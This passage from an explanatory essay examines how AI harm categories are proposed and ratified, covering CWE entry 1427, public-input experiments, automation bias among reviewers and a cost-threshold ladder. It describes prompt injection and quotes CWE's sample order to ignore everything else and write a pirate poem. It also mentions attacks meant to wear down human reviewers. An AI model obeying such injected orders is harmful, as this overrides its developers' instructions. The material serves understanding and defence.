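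The records therefore increased sixfold and the estimated cases at least 5,000-fold. Nine of the 12 records were individual cases or reports of safety tests. Nearly all the cases must have come from the other three, which combined many people's experiences, and one of which used a statement by OpenAI about its users. Neither increase shows how much more dangerous chatbots became, because the number of people using them and journalists' interest in the subject also changed.

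### Incidents that fit no category

CSET's framework has an "Other" class for both tangible and intangible harm, because Hoffmann and Frase expected new kinds to emerge. The tracker's 13 categories have no "Other" class. An incident whose only harm was missing from the list could be rated "Negligible" in every column and would look the same as a harmless one.

A residual class can also group unlike incidents together. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of security problem or mark them "out of scope". The study treats "out of scope" as a correct answer for a real harm that isn't a weakness in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool. That is reasonable for a security list, but the models were told to use the label whenever none of the 20 entries fitted, so a new kind of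 language-model weakness could get the same label as the hiring tool. Someone looking for new entries would have to separate the two.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which a taxonomy goes out of date. If a taxonomy of AI techniques had been written before the transformer, the design behind current language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Its editors could keep revising it, but figures from different years would no longer be comparable.

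Another response is to write a list long enough to cover every harm. In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) propose 66 types of harm and report that these cover every one of more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents. They also tested the list on 16 major works of science fiction. Complete coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the types, "AI and Automation Harm", could fit almost any incident in the repository.

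A database can recover from a bad label more easily than a guardrail can. AIID keeps the original reports, so an incident that fits no current category can be reclassified when someone writes a better one. A company that deletes conversations its classifier marked "safe" can't reclassify them later. Mylius gives the chance to reclassify old data as one reason for automating classification.

### How prompt injection joined the CWE list

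Software security has a more formal way to add categories. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, lists the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable. Companies use its entry numbers to describe the cause of a particular flaw. By the end of 2024 it listed 940 weaknesses.

Anyone can propose another through a web form. CWE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* divide the process into 18 phases, from receipt to closure, in four stages:

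1. The submitter sends a name, a short description, references and related weaknesses. CWE's staff check these against published lists of common problems and excluded subjects, discuss any problems with the submitter, and accept or reject the proposal.
2. If they accept it, the submitter supplies full details, such as examples of faulty code, likely consequences and ways to prevent the mistake.
3. The staff write the entry and give it a number.
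4. The entry appears in the next version of the list.

People often describe an attack when they should describe the mistake that allows it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. CWE's example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two weaknesses. A user types the second weakness's number, followed by an order to ignore everything else and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The order is the attack, while the weakness is that the program gives the model no reliable way to tell the user's text from the developer's instructions.

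According to CWE's *News & Events* (2024), the programme announced a working group in June 2024 to find gaps in its coverage of AI. Eleven days later, on 21 June, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted prompt injection as a weakness. A new version of the list in July included it only as an example under existing entries. The working group gave feedback over several meetings, and on 19 November CWE published the entry as number 1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". ("Neutralization" means making untrusted input safe to use.) The entry lists "prompt injection" as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term.

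The process took five months. By then the attack was well known, and another security organisation, OWASP, had ranked it first on its list of language-model risks in 2023. The delay produced a fairly careful definition, though its boundary is still unclear. The entry warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may contain malicious text, but a note says another weakness may fit better when a program trusted a source it shouldn't have.

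The entry credits the submitter and the working group, and dates two later changes. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, used the entry in October 2026, when it assigned number 1427 to a flaw that could let a user insert content into an AI agent's instructions (GCVE, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab*, 2026).

The MIT tracker could publish a similar history for its three new categories with little effort. CWE isn't completely open either, since people have to email its staff for access to follow a proposal under consideration, and its guidelines have no appeals procedure. CWE's decisions are also easier, because whether a program mixes up two kinds of text is mostly a technical matter, and its staff don't have to decide whether a referee's embarrassment is a harm.

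### Whether one taxonomy would be better

The argument for keeping several taxonomies is strongest when they answer different questions. An engineer wants to know why a system failed and a regulator wants to know who got hurt, so one list would serve at least one of them badly. Several lists also keep disagreement visible. CSET's second edition left out psychological harm, which AIAAIC's taxonomy included, and a comparison by Abercrombie and colleagues made the gap easy to see. If CSET's list had been the only one, critics of the omission would have had less to point to.

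Incident counts are hard to compare across databases. Hoffmann and Frase note that AIID and AIAAIC both show a steep rise in incidents but have very different totals, probably because they define and collect incidents differently. Language models have made part of this problem easier to solve. Allmendinger and colleagues used them to classify incidents from all three databases under one list of 24 risks, which would have been an enormous job for human annotators. However, relabelling can't recover incidents that a database never collected.

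The choice of risk categories also changes how many incidents appear to involve undisclosed risks. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' US securities filings had disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. With 24 types, half of the incidents involved a risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. For the same incidents and filings, the share was 42% with seven broad types and 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure.

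The other objection to plural taxonomies is that nobody has to act on any of them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of the incidents led the company to change its filings in a way that referred to the incident. This is weak evidence of inaction, because filings cover what matters to investors and a company may fix a fault without mentioning it there. A single taxonomy wouldn't change much by itself, since AIID has no power over companies.

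When a category creates a duty, however, people need one definition. AIID can leave open whether the student's fear was a harm, but a company with 15 days to report a serious incident can't. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that legal definitions must eventually be reconciled, while a database can usefully keep several taxonomies at once.

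## Who should ratify, and with what effect

A company that closes accounts under a harm category needs one definition and one penalty, and someone has to choose them. The candidates are the developer's safety staff, the customer who deploys the classifier, an independent board, the people affected, a regulator, and another AI model.

### Staff and customers

The developer's safety staff know the evidence best. They can read the conversations, test a definition the same day and see how attackers respond. They are also fast. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on each new threat, including the decision to confirm it.

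The main objection to having the safety team ratify new categories is that its members work for the company. Domino and Weedon point out that the institutions that build risk taxonomies have their own incentives and build them for particular purposes. A safety team will find it easier to approve a category that restricts users than one that obliges its employer to keep an unprofitable product running. Conflicts of interest can also arise within the team. If managers judge analysts by how many threats they close, an analyst gains whenever a cluster counts as a threat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review AI output if they benefit from its approval.

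Customers have a good claim to ratify harm categories for their own service, but a weak one to ratify them for other people's. A bank knows what its regulator forbids and what people ask its chatbot, and it has to deal with the complaints when the chatbot refuses. But a category that suits the bank may not suit other customers. If the developer retrains one guardrail for everybody, the bank's rule against betting advice could also stop a newspaper's chatbot from explaining odds. A guardrail that takes written rules mostly avoids this problem, because the developer can switch the category on for the bank alone.

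### Boards and regulators

Members of an independent board can refuse a proposal without risking their jobs, and they can publish their reasons. Meta's Oversight Board did this well in the case of "shaheed", though the review took over a year. A board depends on the company for its evidence, so it can't rule on a cluster that staff never send it. A board is therefore better suited to reviewing a few disputed categories with heavy penalties than to reviewing new proposals every week.

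A regulator can bind companies that would prefer to do nothing, and in a democracy it answers, at least indirectly, to voters. It is also slow, since even the EU's delegated acts, the quick way to extend the high-risk list, leave three to six months for objections. More seriously, governments have an interest in some categories. A government that could add "false claims about the army" to every guardrail in the country would have a powerful way to silence its critics. Vetoes and court challenges take time, but they make such abuse harder.

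### The people affected

Carmita Wood and the women she met in Ithaca recognised sexual harassment long before the officials who rejected her claim. That is the best argument for asking the people affected. But a category usually affects at least two groups. People who receive abusive messages and people who might lose their accounts for sending them will probably want different definitions of harassment.

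The best-documented experiment in public input concerned a chatbot's general principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained one model on the resulting rules and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about as well on language and mathematics.

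The organisers still made many of the important choices. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. Moderation left 275 statements. One statement, that the AI should report illegal activity, was removed because training alone couldn't make the model do that. The organisers then kept enough of the most popular statements to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's list. Huang and colleagues describe these choices openly, and most seem reasonable, but a different team could have produced a noticeably different set of rules from the same votes.

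*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers that. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group $g$ would agree with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

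Suppose two-thirds of the participants are in one group and the rest are in another, and 95% of the first group and 50% of the second agree with a statement. Overall, 80% of the participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the organisers would leave the statement out. This scoring protects a large minority but does little for a group that makes up 3% of the participants, because its votes are counted within one of the two larger groups.

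Companies have also kept the final decision. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used in training Claude 3. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as one of several influences on the document, which the company revises itself. This kind of consultation can improve a rule without ratifying it.

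Neither project asked people to accept a harm category that carried a penalty. A representative sample may also be the wrong group to ask, because a thousand adults might include only a handful who have grieved for an AI companion, and the rest would be voting on an experience they had never had.

### Another AI model

A second model can read every conversation in a cluster, whereas a human reviewer might get bored. A model from another developer may catch mistakes that the first developer's models share.

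Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave eight models from five companies the same 15 workplace interviews on each of six themes, and had each model write its own list of categories. The models then used the lists to label 13,166 passages. Average list length ranged from 15 to 25 categories across the models, so a company that switched models could also change the number of categories in its taxonomy.

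When a model applied its own lists three times, average agreement between its runs was between 0.76 and 0.92, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. When all eight models applied the same lists, agreement between them was about 0.69. The lists differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that asking a model to check its own verdict is a weak test, since it tends to repeat itself. Tamme and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so they couldn't determine which model was right.

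A second model would be more useful as a critic than as the ratifier. For example, it could write the best case against a proposal before a person decides. Letting it ratify categories wouldn't really take people out of the decision, because somebody at the company would still choose the model and write its instructions.

### Whether reviewers overturn anything

People may approve whatever software suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with AI tools, but its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

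Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect human labelling. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When the workers could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. One label, for people who based their decision on data, applied to four quotations without suggestions and 19 with them. A new harm category could likewise seem much more common just because a model had suggested it to the reviewers.

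But the workers may have been right to accept the suggestions. In a blind comparison in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators preferred labels written by models to labels written by people 58 times out of 95. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers have stopped thinking. A better test is to give them suggestions known to be wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules. A bad harm category is likely to have this last kind of fault, because the conversations are real and the name sounds sensible, but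 the definition covers the wrong things.

A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. This is a reason to include a sceptic among the reviewers, though sceptics also rejected more correct answers.

Safety staff are specialists, and the evidence on specialists is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 tissue assessments (about 7%). That figure understates their susceptibility, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right.

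People also err by rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and members of the public both did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. Staff could similarly dismiss a genuine harm because software found it. But *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people accept a conclusion on less evidence, and that expertise didn't prevent this.

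*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to a review of proposed categories. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics. The two who received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 finished with 12, while the two without it finished with 27. The experts with the list exercised judgement mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics, and they added few of their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, one of which was policing and surveillance.

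With only two people in each group, the difference could come from their personal habits, but it suggests that reviewers are better at removing bad proposals than at noticing missing categories. A company could guard against omissions by having reviewers read some unlabelled conversations and write down their own categories before seeing the software's.

### Whether a human must always decide

A human decision is worth requiring because finding a pattern doesn't establish that it is harmful, and because a person can stop an attacker from planting a false category. Sangfor has its staff confirm each threat partly for the second reason.

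Attackers can target reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the original conversations, not just the model's summaries.

The case against a human decision is that review is slow, and a tired reviewer adds little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, a programming tool that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Researchers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after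 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify switching users to the automated check. The testers were working in a practice environment where they had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than people working on their own projects. Even so, the drop during a session is a serious warning for any company that sends its reviewers a long queue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, but people also have a reason to read a plan carefully, because it determines much of what happens next. A proposed category is more like a plan than a routine permission request, as long as reviewers don't get 50 a day. Sangfor's rate of 15 threats in two months would be manageable.

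According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. A company that does this has to check that its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a warning sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring they can overrule the system without hurting their careers. A company could test whether reviewers catch and reject bad categories by occasionally adding an invented one to the queue.

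A human therefore does not always have to decide. Software can start counting cases in a proposed category, without acting on them, under a rule staff wrote in advance. A person should decide before anyone loses an account because of the category, since that decision requires a judgement about harm and someone must be accountable for it.

### What each mistake would cost

A standard calculation from decision theory shows why the required evidence depends on the consequence. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed category is a genuine harm. Wrongly accepting it costs $C$, and wrongly rejecting it costs $H$. The expected cost of accepting is $(1-p)C$, and the expected cost of rejecting is $pH$. Accepting is better when $(1-p)C < pH$, which can be rearranged as:

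$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the company only counts conversations, a wrongly accepted category wastes a little computing and staff time, while a wrongly rejected one could leave a serious harm unnoticed. If the ratio of $C$ to $H$ is 1:99, the threshold is 1%. If the company closes accounts, a wrongly accepted category takes away innocent people's work and contacts, while a wrongly rejected one may matter less because the company can still block individual replies. If the ratio is 3:1, the threshold is 75%. A company that puts the probability at 40% should therefore count conversations in the category but not close accounts over it.

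Counting can also lead to better evidence. Suppose the company follows up some of the users, and a study of this kind supports the category 90% of the time if the harm is genuine and 15% of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise the probability from 40% to 80%:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.36}{0.45} = 0.8$$

That would pass the threshold for closing accounts, but the formula assumes that accepting a genuine category costs nothing. In practice the classifier will still flag some innocent users. If $K$ is the cost of those mistakes when the category is genuine, the threshold becomes:

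$$p > \frac{C}{C+H-K}$$

With $C = 3$, $H = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the threshold rises from 75% to about 86%, so even the positive study isn't enough to reach it. If the mistakes do as much harm as the category prevents ($K = H$), the threshold is 100%, and the company gains nothing by closing accounts even if everybody agrees that the harm is real.

A single probability also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about values. Suppose staff are 90% sure that a pattern causes serious distress, and 60% sure that such distress should count as a harm. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Perfect evidence about the distress would raise it only to 60%, still short of 75%, so someone has to settle the moral question. If staff record the two numbers separately, they can see whether another study would help.

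Users who lose their accounts unfairly bear most of $C$, while the victims of an unrecognised harm bear most of $H$. The company that chooses the ratio may bear little of either, and concerns about lawsuits or lost subscriptions may influence its choice. Two honest people can agree on the probability and still disagree about the decision, because one gives more weight to the suspended user and the other to the victim. Whoever ratifies the category should therefore also approve the ratio and publish it.

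### A ladder of provisional status

A company can apply this reasoning by making a category's consequences more serious in steps. The ratios and time limits in the table are only examples.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | $C:H$ | Threshold | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Software counts matching conversations | Software, under a rule staff wrote | 1:99 | 1% | 3 months |
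| Study | Staff read a sample and test a definition | A named member of staff | 1:9 | 10% | 6 months |
| Respond | The chatbot refuses, warns or offers help | Staff who didn't propose the category, with the customer | 1:1 | 50% | 1 year |
| Penalise | The company restricts or closes accounts | A panel with outside members | 3:1 | 75% | 2 years |

The company should tell users that it counts and studies provisional categories, though it may need to keep the details of a scam secret. Users should normally be able to read a category's definition before the chatbot starts to respond differently because of it. Penalties should apply only to what users do after the definition is available to them.

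At each step, whoever decides records the definition, the two probabilities, the cost ratio, the alternatives and any dissent. Regulators can also use this record. If several companies have tried a category and published their results, a regulator has a much better basis for requiring it everywhere.

A category expires unless someone renews it with reasons, so it can't stay provisional for years as internet gaming disorder has in the DSM. Users need two kinds of appeal, one to argue that a label doesn't fit their conversation and another to argue that the category is wrong. Successful appeals against a label also help the company estimate $K$. When the company retires a category, it should keep the old definition and its dates, and restore accounts it closed only because of that category.

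One objection is that categories may rise up the ladder automatically. Staff who have studied a category for six months will be reluctant to drop it, and managers get used to seeing it on a chart. Having different people decide at each step and letting categories expire by default should both help. Another objection is that the ladder is too slow for something like a dangerous tip about a gas leak. The staff on duty could be allowed to block such content immediately for 30 days, with no effect on anyone's account.

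Even a silent count of users who mention being gay could put them in danger if the list leaked or a government demanded it. The 1% threshold would be far too low for a category like that, and the company may have to refuse to count it at all.

### An illustration: grief over a lost AI companion

The company and its decisions in this example are invented. The category, "Grief from AI Companion Discontinuation or Persona Drift", comes from the Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues.

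Suppose a company that runs companion chatbots notices similar complaints after it retires a model. Staff think there is a 50% chance that the complaints reflect serious distress, and a 50% chance that such distress should count as a harm the company is responsible for. The probability that both are true is 25%, which is easily enough to justify counting the complaints and also enough to justify a study.

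The staff begin with the published definition, which covers software updates, retired models and account bans that erase a companion. It requires a psychological attachment, which separates the category from ordinary loss of data. Some cases are hard to place, such as a Reddit user who wrote that they didn't want an "AI friend" and just missed the model's tone. The staff decide that missing a style of writing isn't enough, and limit the category to distress that disrupts someone's sleep, work or relationships for more than two weeks. They also set aside gradual changes of personality, because these may need a different remedy.

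Three months after the model's retirement, they survey users who have agreed to take part. The results raise the factual probability to 80%. The moral probability stays at 50%, because the survey can't show whether a company wrongs its customers by withdrawing a product they love. Some staff think any business may stop selling something. Others reply that this company designed its chatbot to encourage attachment, and so owes its users more care when it ends the service. The combined probability is now 40%.

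That is below the usual 50% threshold for a response, but some responses do less harm than others if the category turns out to be a mistake. Rowe and colleagues mention advance notice, a gradual wind-down, and chat histories that users can save and read. If the company took these steps in error, it would mainly have paid to run an old model for a few extra months. With a ratio of 1:3, the threshold is 25%, so the company adopts these measures. It doesn't make the chatbot interrupt grieving users with mental health advice, because that would harm users more if the company were wrong. The Reddit user who missed the model's tone had also objected to people who call such users "delusional".

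The product managers shouldn't make this decision alone, because running the old model comes out of their budget. A panel could include former users and a clinician who treats grief. The users might ask the company to keep the model running forever. The clinician might answer that this would deepen their dependence on it, which the Reddit taxonomy lists as a separate harm. The panel could then choose 60 days' notice and record the disagreement.

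The category expires after a year unless the panel renews it. At the next retirement, the company gives a randomly chosen half of its users 60 days' notice and the other half 120. If the longer notice reduces distress, the panel can extend it to everyone. If hardly anyone in either group is distressed, the panel has to find out why before it drops the category, because the notice itself may be preventing distress.

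The category should never reach the last step, closing accounts. The grieving users haven't done anything wrong, and the published definition lists account bans as one cause of this grief, so closing their accounts could cause the harm the company was trying to prevent.
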